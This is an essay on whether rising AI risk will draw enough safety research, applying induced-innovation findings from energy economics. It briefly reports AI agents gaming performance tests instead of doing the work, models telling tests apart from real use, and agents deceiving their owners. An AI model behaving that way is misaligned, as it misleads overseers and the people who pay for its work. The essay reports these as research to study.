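# Will Rising AI Risk Induce Enough Safety Research to Keep Pace? The Evidence from Environmental and Energy Economics

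## The question, and what keeping pace would mean

Induced innovation is research prompted by a change in prices, demand or damage rather than by curiosity or chance. When fuel becomes expensive, engineers work harder on engines that burn less of it. Environmental and energy economists have measured this process for decades. Some people now expect it to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe. They reason that as AI systems become more capable and more dangerous, people will demand protection, and that demand will pay for safety research. Safety research could well grow, but still too slowly to keep pace with the risk.

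### From Hicks's factories to AI

The British economist John Hicks proposed the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) to explain why most of the important inventions he could think of saved labour. Hardly any clearly saved capital, and the standard example of one that did was wireless. Hicks argued that capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive, and that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", aimed at using less of whatever has become more expensive. He considered two other explanations but found them insufficient. Labour-saving inventions might only seem more common because they cause more social friction and so attract more notice, or the pattern might reflect the kind of science that industry happened to have available.

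Hicks called inventions of this kind induced and all others autonomous. He saw no reason for autonomous inventions to favour saving labour, so he concluded that the overall bias towards labour-saving came from induced ones. Anyone who counts AI safety papers needs the same distinction, because some of those papers would have appeared without any rise in danger. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents to separate the effects of energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge, and found that both strongly increased energy-saving invention. Hicks also noticed that a price change sometimes leads people to a method that would have been profitable even before the change. Similarly, a safety technique that also makes the product work better would stay in use even if the danger went away.

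A comment on the essay *Want to win the AGI race?* spells out the hope for AI more fully, on behalf of the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people at nearly all mental work.) On this reading, pressure for safety comes partly from customers who want safe products, and the rest comes from governments, public campaigns and perhaps industry standards, because the public will "wake up" to catastrophic risk soon enough to block the release of a very powerful model that does not do what its makers intend.

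That is some distance from Hicks's factory. An employer who faces rising wages sees them on the payroll, decides whether to look for a machine, and keeps the savings. No comparable bill arrives for a risk of catastrophe. For the mechanism to carry over to AI, four premises have to hold:

1. Rising AI risk produces a signal: a cost, a lost customer, a new law, a public scare.
2. The signal reaches the people who direct research.
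3. Research responds, so that more of it goes to safety than would have gone there anyway.
4. The response removes enough of the risk, and does so in time.

Hicks wanted to explain the direction of invention, so his claim did not require invention to respond enough or in time. Nobody expects labour-saving machines to hold a country's wage bill constant. "Inventive activity usually makes itself felt quickly enough", he wrote, and he thought a long failure to adapt to new circumstances was unlikely on a large scale, but he offered no measurement for this. The consequences of delay also differ, because a factory that adapts five years late loses some profit, while the harm a dangerous technology does in those five years may be the whole problem.

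### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research means training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Safety research is work that makes models less likely to cause harm. A car maker does capability research when it builds a faster engine and safety research when it crash-tests the body.

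Alignment research is the part of safety research that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A taxi driver who knows every street but takes a longer route to raise the fare is capable but poorly aligned. Safety research also includes work on preventing misuse, because a system aligned with its user can still help that user do harm, just as a taxi driver can help a bank robber by taking him where he wants to go.

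An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision causing it, such as the smoke from a neighbour's bonfire. Pinter (2026) models an AI externality in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, and an agent may spend some of it on passing performance tests instead of delivering the software its owner wanted. The owner loses income as a result, and so has a reason to care. But in Pinter's model, the total diversion across all firms also raises the probability of a loss that hits the whole economy. Each firm takes that probability as given, so it ignores the danger its own agent adds for the others. Economists use the term "price signal" for a cost or reward that falls on the people who decide on research and shows them that a problem is worth solving. Where a harm is an externality, that signal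 is missing or too weak. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks.

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. If the price of petrol rises by 10 percent and drivers buy 3 percent less, their elasticity of demand is −0.3. For large changes, the elasticity is used as an exponent. Gan assumes that the speed of capability research has an elasticity of one half with respect to computing power, so four times the computing power gives twice the speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same elasticity to calculate that halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research would still leave about 71 percent of the original speed.

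There are two ways to deal with a harm. Mitigation makes it smaller or less likely at its source, while adaptation reduces one's own losses from a harm that happens anyway. With AI, a developer mitigates by training a model to refuse requests for malicious software, and a hospital adapts by strengthening its own network against attack. Research can go into either, and a rise in danger may well lead to a lot of adaptation and very little mitigation.

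### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

Safety can keep pace with AI in three senses. The least demanding is that safety effort grows, with more staff, papers or computing power devoted to safety each year. A stricter sense is that the safety share grows, meaning the fraction of all AI research effort that goes to safety research. The third sense, the one that bears on whether people come to harm, is that residual risk does not rise as capability grows. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures.

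Effort and share can both grow while the danger grows too, as clean energy shows. In *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects about $2.2 trillion of investment in 2026 to go to renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, efficiency and electrification, against about $1.2 trillion for oil, gas and coal. Around 2015, by the IEA's figures, investment in fossil fuel supply was 30 percent higher than investment in electricity generation, grids and storage; by 2025, electricity investment was about 50 percent higher. Yet in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the Global Carbon Budget, an annual international account of carbon, projects that total carbon dioxide emissions will rise this year from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Emissions from fossil fuels alone should fall by 0.4 percent, partly because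 of the Iran conflict. The concentration in the atmosphere, which drives the warming, will reach 427.7 parts per million, 54 percent above its pre-industrial level.

These figures are only an analogy, because they measure investment, mostly in building things rather than in research. They also do not show that the effort was useless. Total emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 percent a year over the decade before. But carbon dioxide is still building up rapidly in the atmosphere, and the danger rises with it.

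Models of AI and of technology in general give the same pattern. In Gan's scenario the company's computing power grows eightfold over 18 months and a constant 5 percent of it goes to safety research. Safety effort therefore also grows eightfold, about as fast an expansion as any research field could hope for. The probability of a catastrophic loss of control over the period is nonetheless 75 percent. (Gan takes that number from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from data.)

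Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models the general case of technologies that could end civilisation. The yearly danger is proportional to consumption raised to the power ε, divided by safety spending raised to the power β. If a fixed fraction of scientists and workers always works on safety, consumption and safety spending grow at the same rate for ever. The danger then shrinks towards zero if β exceeds ε, but grows without limit if ε exceeds β, even though safety spending keeps growing.

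In Pinter's model, safety effort can also achieve less than it seems to because wages adjust. When a single firm spends more on checking its AI agents, the agents divert less. When all firms do so, the agents do more useful work, firms compete for the people who work alongside them, and wages rise. Useful work then earns less profit, which partly restores the agents' reason to divert. More spending on checking alone does not necessarily leave people better off.

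For "keeping pace" to reassure anyone, it must mean at least that residual risk does not rise, because even a constant risk accumulates. Gan points out that a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Over five years, the same hazard adds up to about 45 percent.

### A condition for level risk

A small formula makes it possible to see how strong a response would have to be. It is this report's own illustration, with round numbers that nobody has measured for AI. Let R stand for residual risk, C for capability and S for the stock of safety knowledge, each with a starting value of 1, and suppose that

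R = C^a / S^b

This form comes from Aschenbrenner, with capability in place of consumption. The number a is the elasticity of risk with respect to capability. The number b is the strength of safety knowledge, meaning that one percent more of it cuts risk by about b percent. For R to stay at 1, S^b has to grow by the same factor as C^a, so S has to grow in proportion to C^(a/b). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, each doubling of capability requires four times the safety knowledge.

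How much S actually grows depends on what people respond to. Suppose they respond to the risk they still face, with elasticity e, so that S = R^e. Putting this into the formula gives R = C^a / R^(be). Multiplying both sides by R^(be) gives R^(1+be) = C^a, and therefore

R = C^(a/(1+be))

The exponent is smaller than a, so the response slows the rise of risk. But the exponent is above zero however large e is, so the response never stops the rise. This is because safety knowledge grows here only when residual risk has grown, so holding risk level would remove the incentive for the research needed to keep it level.

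Now suppose that people respond to the unmitigated risk C^a, the danger the systems would pose with no safety measures at all. Then S = C^(ae) and

R = C^(a(1−be))

In this case, the incentive to do safety research remains even when the research succeeds. Risk stays level if b times e equals 1 and falls if the product is larger. If b is 0.5, e must be 2 to keep risk level, so each one percent rise in danger would have to lead to two percent more safety knowledge.

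The table shows this for one doubling of capability, with a = 1, b = 0.5 and e = 0.5. The last column gives the offset share, which is the fraction of the potential damage (here, the added risk) that the induced research removes.

| What safety research follows | Safety knowledge grows to | Residual risk rises to | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Residual risk | 1.32 | 1.74 | 26% |
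| Unmitigated risk | 1.41 | 1.68 | 32% |
| Growth needed for level risk | 4.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The shortfall compounds with each doubling. After five doublings, residual risk is 32 times its starting value if research does not respond, 16 times if research follows residual risk, and about 13 times if research follows unmitigated risk.

In practice, people respond to both residual and unmitigated risk. Customers, journalists and courts mostly see residual risk, in the form of harms that got past the safeguards. Developers can see some of the unmitigated risk by testing a model before release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also warn that such tests are becoming less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.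 If that continues, developers will see less and less of the unmitigated risk, and responding to that kind of risk is what could, at least in principle, hold risk steady.

Safety knowledge may also grow for reasons other than danger, as Hicks's autonomous inventions did, and this growth could close the gap. Researchers may be curious, charities or governments may fund them, or AI may make them faster. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, for the view that safety researchers who work with current models get much more done than those of a few years ago. In the worked example, these other causes must multiply safety knowledge by a further 2.8 if research follows unmitigated risk. If it follows residual risk, they must supply the whole fourfold increase, because risk that stays level induces none of it.

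The alternative is a binding standard that fixes R. Capability may then grow only as fast as safety knowledge allows. In the example, doubling safety knowledge would allow capability to rise by 41 percent. Gan studies a rule of this kind, a ceiling on the monthly hazard. A company that reaches the ceiling slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard without protection is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it nearly six times. That takes at least 17 months with every chip used for safety research. The real figure might be far higher or lower because, as Gan writes, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard."

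The formula assumes that risk rises smoothly in one particular way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that other smooth shapes are just as easy to write down. In one, steady exponential growth raises the danger by the same amount each year, and in another the danger never passes an upper limit. Risk may also not rise smoothly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which developers can handle AI safely up to a certain level of capability. Safety research extends this "safety range". Once a system passes it, deployment is no longer safe, and an offset share of 32 percent would mean very little.

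Another simplification works in the opposite direction. The formula ties the amount of safety knowledge to the amount of risk at the same moment. In Gan's model, knowledge accumulates, and each addition of a fixed size halves the hazard at a given level of capability. If research followed residual risk under those conditions, a constant risk could sustain a constant stream of research, and risk might settle at a plateau, though possibly a high one. So "never stops" holds for the formula above, but not necessarily in general.

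The formula also leaves out delay, which makes the research response look more effective than it would be. In the favourable case, research follows unmitigated risk and b times e is exactly 1, so risk should stay level. But if the new knowledge is delayed by as long as capability takes to double, residual risk doubles before any of the response arrives, and it stays at twice its starting level for as long as capability keeps growing at that rate.

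## What steers research toward a problem or away from it, in theory

Hicks explained why an employer wants to save labour when wages rise, but not why an inventor would choose that problem over another. In 1964 the economist Charles Kennedy proposed that firms choose, from a fixed set of possible improvements, the one that cuts their costs most. Suppose a firm can have either a method that needs 3 percent less labour, or a method that needs 1 percent less labour and 3 percent less capital. If wages make up 70 percent of its costs and capital the rest, the labour-saving method cuts total costs by 2.1 percent and the mixed method by only 1.6 percent. If capital makes up 70 percent instead, the mixed method saves more, at 2.4 percent compared with 0.9 percent.

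The American economist William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that nobody in this theory does the research or pays for it. Firms choose from a menu that is simply given, and their past choices do not change it, although in reality inventors build on earlier inventions. A theory that takes the stock of knowledge as given cannot explain the path that technology follows. Economists largely lost interest in the theory during the 1970s.

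The expectation that danger will produce AI safety research has a similar gap. It can come true only if the people who do or fund research gain more from safety research than from capability research.

### Scientists who follow the profit

Directed technical change, the theory that eventually answered Nordhaus, explains which of several technologies profit-seeking researchers choose to improve. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) connects the theory to the debates of the 1960s. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applies it to pollution.

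Acemoglu and colleagues model an economy that makes a single final good from a clean input and a dirty input, which they later match to non-fossil and fossil fuels. Workers produce each input with machines built for that input. Only dirty production damages the environment, which recovers by a fixed percentage each period. If environmental quality ever falls to zero, it stays there, and they call this an environmental disaster.

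At the start of each period, every scientist chooses between clean and dirty technology. Chance then assigns her a particular machine in that sector. If she succeeds, the machine's quality rises by a fixed percentage, and she receives a patent that makes her its only seller for one period. Later scientists start from the improved machine. Each scientist wants the highest expected profit, so she looks at this ratio:

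Πc / Πd = (ηc / ηd) × (pc / pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc / Ld) × (Ac / Ad)

The letters c and d stand for clean and dirty. Π is the expected profit from research, η the chance of success, p the price of the input, L the number of workers who produce it, and A the average quality of its machines when the scientist starts work. α is the weight of machines in production, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. When the ratio is above 1, clean research has the higher expected profit.

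The term with p is the price effect. A machine is worth more if the input it makes sells at a high price, and this favours the field that is behind, because its input is scarcer. The term with L is the market-size effect. More machines sell if more people work with them. The term with A is the effect of existing knowledge. A 10 percent improvement adds more value to a good machine than to a poor one, which favours the field that is ahead. This is a source of path dependence, the tendency of research to continue in fields where knowledge has already built up. Economists have since measured that tendency among car makers.

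No term in the formula measures the state of the environment, so a scientist's profit from working on dirty machines does not depend on how polluted the air is. Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a version in which pollution makes workers in both sectors less productive. Because this damage lowers returns in both sectors alike, it gives nobody a reason to switch. Without policy, either that economy ends in disaster or its consumption shrinks towards zero.

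### Why substitutability decides the outcome

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers replace one input with another when relative prices change. Acemoglu and colleagues write it as ε, which is unrelated to the ε in Aschenbrenner's formula for danger. Two inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1, as with coal power and wind power. They are complements if ε is below 1, as with printers and ink, where more of one is little use without more of the other.

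Prices and employment in the model themselves depend on the quality of the machines, so the profit ratio simplifies. Better machines make an input cheaper, by exactly enough for the price effect to cancel the effect of existing knowledge. If clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, the knowledge term halves the reward for clean research and the price term doubles it. Market size is left to settle the matter, and it follows

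Lc / Ld = (Ac / Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1))

The exponent is positive when the inputs are substitutes, so the field with better machines also has the larger market. When they are complements, it is negative and the lagging field has the larger market, because more workers must go into making the scarce input.

The table shows this for clean machines half as good as dirty ones, with α at one third and equal chances of success. The calculation leaves out the small change in quality during the period.

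| | Substitutes (ε = 3) | Complements (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Price effect | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Existing knowledge | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Market size | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Profit from clean research for each dollar from dirty research | $0.40 | $1.26 |

In the substitutes case every scientist chooses dirty research, so dirty machines improve while clean ones do not. Once dirty machines are four times as good, clean research earns 16 cents for each dollar from dirty research. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that dirty production grows without limit, so the market alone always leads to disaster. They also find that if the inputs are close enough substitutes, disaster comes sooner when scientists follow profit than when they are assigned to the two fields at random.

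In the complements case, scientists choose clean research until clean machines have caught up, then split between the two fields, evenly if the chances of success are equal. This is the automatic response that optimists about AI safety have in mind. Buyers cannot do without the clean input, so a shortage raises its price and draws more research into it.

Yet this economy also ends in disaster, only later. When the inputs are complements, output of the final good can keep growing only if dirty production does too, and the damage depends on the amount of dirty production. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that only an end to long-run growth would prevent disaster in this case. A research field can thus attract half of all scientists while the harm it is meant to prevent keeps growing.

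That result is too pessimistic for AI. In the basic model, clean technology never makes a dirty machine less dirty, so the only way to reduce the damage is to use fewer dirty inputs. Safety research, however, can directly lower the danger of a given AI system. Whether that is enough to keep risk level depends on the condition in the previous section.

### A temporary push, and the cost of waiting

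Path dependence reinforces the market's mistake, but it can also help clean technology. A government can get scientists to switch to clean research by subsidising its profits, and each period they spend on clean machines narrows the gap with dirty technology. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, it has the larger market, and scientists keep working on it after the subsidy ends.

In the example where ε is 3, the subsidy has to raise the profit from clean research by about 150 percent at the start. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that research improves machines by 2 percent a year, and at that rate clean machines take 35 years to catch up. If the government waits ten years, dirty machines improve by a further 22 percent. The starting subsidy then has to be about 230 percent, and catching up takes 45 years.

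A temporary subsidy prevents disaster only if the environment starts in good enough condition and the clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes, which means ε of at least 1.5 when α is one third. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, policy has to be permanent, because dirty production keeps growing even after all research moves to clean technology. Better clean technology makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the dirty input.

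Acemoglu and colleagues also calculated the cost of waiting before the government adopts the best possible policy, expressed as an equivalent permanent cut in consumption. This cost depends heavily on ε and on the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it lies in the future.

| Delay | ε = 10, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 10, discount rate 1.5% | ε = 3, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
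|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

Waiting ten years costs about 200 times as much in the first column as in the last, so the model does not support a general claim that delay is ruinous. Delay costs more when the inputs are closer substitutes, because progress in dirty technology during the wait is then largely wasted once the economy switches.

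Redirecting research is also much faster than changing what the economy uses. With ε at 3 and the lower discount rate, the best policy moves all scientists to clean technology at once, but clean inputs take more than a century to reach 90 percent of production. With ε at 10, they take 30 years.

### When research starts a transition by itself

In the 2012 model, research can shift away from dirty technology without government intervention in one case. If the dirty input uses a resource that becomes more expensive as it runs out, dirty production loses its market and scientists eventually leave the field. But the rising price reflects the scarcity of coal or oil, not the damage from burning them, and the atmosphere may well reach its capacity to absorb carbon before the reserves run out.

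In *Innovation-Led Transitions in Energy Supply*, Lemoine (2024) found that innovation can also start a transition between energy sources, without policy or depletion. He argues that this fits history better, since new technology mattered more than depletion in past changes of fuel. In the working-paper version, Lemoine (2017) models each type of energy as a combination of a resource and machines, such as coal and steam engines. Earlier models assumed that the elasticity of substitution between the two was exactly 1. Lemoine lets it vary and proves that innovation can start a transition on its own only if the elasticity is below 1, meaning that the resource and machines are complements.

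A better steam engine is of limited use without more coal. As engines improve, the work they can do becomes plentiful relative to the coal available, so the price of that work falls sharply and the next improvement earns less. Eventually scientists can earn more in a less advanced field. They move first, and the economy begins to change the resource it uses only afterwards. This can happen even though the types of energy are substitutes for one another (Lemoine sets the elasticity of substitution at 1.8). In the 2012 model, research in that case stays in the leading field permanently.

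Lemoine sets the elasticity of substitution between resources and machines at 0.4, based on outside estimates. With that value, the model correctly shows coal dominating the late twentieth century. With a value of 1.5, it wrongly shows gas dominating the past, and it has coal dominating for centuries to come.

So a market can correct itself, but in Lemoine's results it does so very late. Without policy, renewables take a couple of centuries to become the main source of energy, while warming passes 2°C in less than one. Coal and gas use remains substantial even after the transition. Scientists who leave coal move first to gas, which also emits carbon dioxide, because they seek the most profitable neglected field, whether or not it is harmless.

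An emissions tax starting at $132 per tonne of carbon dioxide brings the switch to renewables forward by two centuries and skips the gas stage. Lemoine finds this tax twice as valuable as the best research subsidy, because a subsidy redirects scientists but cannot reduce fossil fuel use to a trivial level. Acemoglu and colleagues are more hopeful about subsidies, but they also want a carbon tax. Their disagreement stems from whether better clean technology will replace dirty technology or merely be used alongside it.

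For AI, computing power or electricity might correspond to coal. If a shortage of chips limited the gains from better methods for building capable systems, further improvements would earn less and some researchers would turn to other problems. Lemoine's result gives no reason to expect them to turn to safety unless safety is what buyers are short of.

### Are safety and capability complements?

In an AI version of the 2012 model, capability research replaces dirty research, safety research replaces clean research, and buyers want a service that draws on both. Safety and capability are complements for a hospital that wants an AI system to adjust patients' medication. The hospital cannot use even a very capable system if it sometimes gives made-up doses, so each advance in capability makes the missing safety more valuable. The two are substitutes for a company that wants advertising slogans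 and may accept a slightly less safe system if it is slightly more capable.

Suppose capability technology is four times as advanced as safety technology, on some common scale. If ε is 0.5, safety research earns $1.59 in profit for every dollar that capability research earns. If ε is 3, it earns 16 cents. The argument that rising capability will induce more safety research therefore depends on the value of ε, which is hard to know. Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate it even for energy. They reasoned that fossil and non-fossil fuels should be close substitutes and tried values of 3 and 10.

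Buyers' choices would help to settle whether safety and capability are complements or substitutes in AI. If they are complements, buyers should pay a larger premium for safety as systems become more capable. For example, a firm that tolerates occasional errors in a chatbot would pay a lot to avoid them in an agent that can transfer money. If they are substitutes, a jump in capability should be enough to win customers from a safer rival. Customers who switch off safeguards, or pick a model because it refuses fewer requests, are treating that kind of safety as a drawback.

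Developers' budgets offer another way to test whether safety and capability are complements. In the model, the share of research going to the lagging field rises with the gap if ε is below 1 and falls if ε is above 1. If ε is exactly 1, the share stays constant, like the 5 percent in Gan's scenario. If developers raise the safety share after capability jumps ahead, that suggests the two are complements, but only if customers prompted the increase. A new law, a donor or the convictions of the staff could also raise the share, and the increase would then not be evidence about ε.

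Whether safety and capability are complements or substitutes may also depend on how safe the product already is. The model assumes a single ε throughout, but a buyer may need enough safety to make the product usable and care little about any more. Safety and capability would then be complements below that threshold and close substitutes above it. The incentive to do safety research would be strong while products were visibly unreliable, then weaken once they worked well enough to sell, even if they were still dangerous.

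### What the buyer needs and what society needs

Society can need safety badly even when no individual buyer does. As an extreme example, Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their 2012 model that people's welfare falls without limit as the environment approaches ruin, however much they consume. Scientists in the model still choose dirty research, because the profit ratio reflects only what buyers pay for, and buyers get the same use out of the dirty input whether or not the environment is collapsing.

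The same AI system can pose both kinds of risk. A company that lets an agent work on its software will pay a developer who can keep the agent from deleting the database. It has far less reason to pay to stop the same model from helping someone plan an attack on a water supply, since the model writes the company's software equally well either way. Pinter's model has the same split between the owner's loss and the risk that everyone shares. Demand from buyers would draw research towards reliability, and little of it towards the shared risk. How much of the harm from AI falls on the firms that build it is an empirical question.

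Making AI agents safer in the ways buyers want could even increase the harm that buyers do not bear. More reliable agents are easier to sell, so more of them come into use, with access to more systems. If the shared risk rises with the number of agents, research that makes each one more reliable can make the world less safe.

Whether this happens depends on how far the two kinds of safety overlap. A method that stops an agent from deceiving its owner may also make it less likely to deceive others, in which case the owner's spending also protects third parties. Filters that block help with biological weapons are a much less promising case, because ordinary customers notice them only when they block a harmless question.

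Capability research may also produce knowledge that safety researchers can use. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that progress in fossil fuel technology does not carry over to renewables, though they note that their results hold with some carry-over. In AI, the two fields share models, tools and people. If capability research makes safety researchers much more productive, as Amodei believes it has, the safety field may fall behind more slowly than a clean sector that scientists have abandoned. That would weaken path dependence, but it would not by itself give anyone a reason to hire safety researchers.

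Finally, much depends on whether safety is added to a dangerous technology or built into a different one that replaces it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a version of their model without separate clean and dirty inputs, in which scientists can make existing machines either more productive or less polluting. Without intervention, this economy also grows into disaster. A subsidy for cutting pollution can prevent that, but it has to be permanent and it slows growth, because the dirty machines stay in use and keep improving. Much AI safety work resembles this case. Developers train a model to be capable, then test, restrict and monitor it, and they have to repeat this work for the next model. A temporary push would be enough only if researchers found a way to build AI that was safer from the start and could outcompete the existing kind, as wind and solar power can outcompete coal.

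## How strongly research follows energy prices

Directed technical change explains which kinds of research profit encourages, but not how strongly researchers respond. Economists have measured the strength of this response mostly with energy, because its price has moved sharply for reasons that had little to do with research, such as the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74. Energy users also see the price on their bills and can choose products that use less. So the first two of the four premises largely hold for energy, because there is a signal and it reaches manufacturers through their customers. The measurements test the third premise, that research responds to the signal.

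### Air conditioners in the Sears catalogue

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied products rather than patents. They used catalogues from the American retailer Sears to collect the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters sold between 1958 and 1993. They estimated how much more it cost in a given year to build a model that did the same job with less energy.

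This let them separate three kinds of change. Overall progress makes appliances cheaper both to build and to run. A change in the direction of progress makes efficiency cheaper to add. Manufacturers can also sell more of the efficient models they already know how to make. Newell and colleagues allowed three years for price changes to affect the technology, roughly the time a manufacturer needs to redesign a range of appliances.

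The study found no significant effect of energy prices on the overall rate of technological change, but prices did affect its direction for air conditioners. In 1975, cutting a room air conditioner's energy use by 10 percent added about 4 percent to its production cost, and a 10 percent rise in the price of electricity lowered that added cost by about a tenth. For water heaters, prices had no detectable effect on the direction of technological change, although manufacturers did change which models they offered.

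The table breaks down the total gain in the average efficiency of models on sale from 1973 to 1993 (to 1988 for central air conditioners). The shares do not add up to exactly 100 percent because the effects interact.

| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in efficiency | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
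| Share due to efficiency standards | 24% | not estimated | 68% |
| Share due to neither | 43% | 62% | −10% |

High energy prices account for less than a third of the efficiency gain in air conditioners. The rest resembles Hicks's autonomous invention, though Newell and colleagues note that some of it may come from government-funded research, which may itself have been a response to the energy crisis.

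They also found that the efficiency of the room air conditioners and water heaters on sale responded clearly to energy prices only after the government required labels showing energy use. The efficiency of central air conditioners responded without labels, perhaps because people take more care over a large purchase. A customer who cannot tell which of two AI systems is safer is in the same position as an appliance shopper before labels were required.

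### Popp's elasticity and his correction for used-up ideas

Popp used American patents from 1970 to 1994 in eleven energy technologies, including solar power. He measured each technology's share of all successful patent applications by Americans, so that changes in patent law or the size of the economy would not distort the result. His elasticity therefore describes a share of research, which corresponds to safety's share of AI research.

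The long-run elasticity is 0.354. If energy becomes 10 percent more expensive and stays so, energy technologies eventually take up a 3.4 percent larger share of patents. Popp assumes that inventors judge future prices by a weighted average of past ones, in which each year counts for 0.829 times as much as the year after it. On that assumption, half of the response arrives within about 3.7 years, and the average lag is about 4.9 years. (Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, gives both figures with the words "mean" and "median" swapped, but a weight of 0.829 produces them in this order.)

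Patenting in some technologies rose much faster at first. Americans filed 10 solar patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. In an early version of the work, Popp suspected that part of this increase came from existing know-how for some energy sources, which inventors took "off the shelf" once high prices made it worth selling, rather than from new research. A burst of AI safety papers soon after a scare could likewise come from a backlog of ideas, in which case it would be a poor guide to how much research the scare would sustain.

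Patenting in most of the energy technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the decline to inventors using up the good ideas. To test this, he used citations to measure how useful the existing knowledge was. Each American patent lists the earlier patents it draws on, so a patent that many later inventors cite was probably useful to them. Popp estimated how likely each year's patents were to be cited, adjusting for the number of later patents and for changes in citing habits. In most energy technologies, that likelihood fell over time.

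An estimate that ignores the quality of existing knowledge understates the effect of prices. Energy prices were highest when inventors had already found many of the best ideas, so high prices coincide in the data with falling patent numbers. When Popp replaced his measure of knowledge quality with a time trend, the elasticity became negative, which would imply that expensive energy discourages energy research. A trend is a bad substitute because the quality of knowledge does not decline steadily; in fuel cells, for example, it peaked around 1980.

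The 0.354 figure assumes that the quality of knowledge stays constant. The number of patents that follows a price rise can be lower, and can shrink while the price is still high. In the early version, an average year's change in the quality of knowledge moved patenting by 6.8 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for an average year's change in prices. If AI safety is like this, a steady rise in danger will not produce a steady rise in safety research unless the field keeps finding ideas worth pursuing.

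### Car makers and their own past

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) used patents from 80 countries to follow individual firms in the car industry over several decades. They classed patents for the internal combustion engine as dirty and those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean. Their measure of fuel prices includes tax, which matters because fuel taxes differ widely between countries.

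Firms that faced higher fuel prices patented more in clean technology and less in dirty technology. This goes further than Popp's result, since he measured only how much energy-saving research grew.

Aghion and colleagues also found that research is path dependent, meaning that past research shapes later research. Firms with many clean patents tend to produce more of them, and firms with a history in combustion engines tend to stay with engines. Firms also build on others' discoveries. Economists call this benefit to people who did not pay for the research a knowledge spillover. Because most of the industry's knowledge concerned engines, both effects initially held clean research back. Aghion and colleagues simulated how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology. Once it does, path dependence favours clean research, as in the 2012 model, so a price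 rise can achieve more over decades than an elasticity estimated over a few years would suggest.

This seems to clash with Popp's view that a surge of research makes the next discoveries harder. But he too found that inventors do more in a field where they have good knowledge to build on. The difference is how much the newest discoveries add to that knowledge. In a narrow field such as solar heating, new discoveries can come to add little within a decade, while a car maker that turns to electric vehicles has a wide range of new problems to work on. It is hard to know in advance which of these AI safety resembles, and the answer may differ between, say, filters against misuse and methods for understanding how a model works.

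### Who does the extra research

An elasticity doesn't show whether existing researchers work more on a problem or new people take it up. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, traced the careers of 873,256 inventors with at least one patent application related to electricity generation. They used the price of natural gas as the signal because gas power stations compete with wind, solar and nuclear power, and because gas is hard to ship, which makes its price vary widely between regions.

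Inventors who already had a clean patent produced about 5 percent more clean patents when gas became 10 percent more expensive, an elasticity of about 0.5. Newcomers responded more slowly. The number of people whose first patent of any kind was a clean one had an elasticity of about 0.26 with respect to the previous year's gas price, and 0.62 when Dugoua and Gerarden counted three years of prices. Inventors with a background in fossil fuel technology also moved into clean technology, with an elasticity of 0.46 over three years. Dugoua and Gerarden found no detectable response from inventors with patents outside energy.

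Dugoua and Gerarden then calculated that clean patents would rise by 26 percent if gas became 54 percent more expensive for ten years, the equivalent of a carbon price of $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The table compares the inventors of these extra patents with the inventors of clean patents in general.

| Inventor's earlier patents | Share of all clean patents | Share of the extra clean patents |
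|---|---|---|
| Clean electricity | 46% | 71% |
| None | 32% | 23% |
| Outside energy | 19% | −1% (no clear effect) |
| Fossil fuels, efficiency, biomass or waste only | 4% | 7% |
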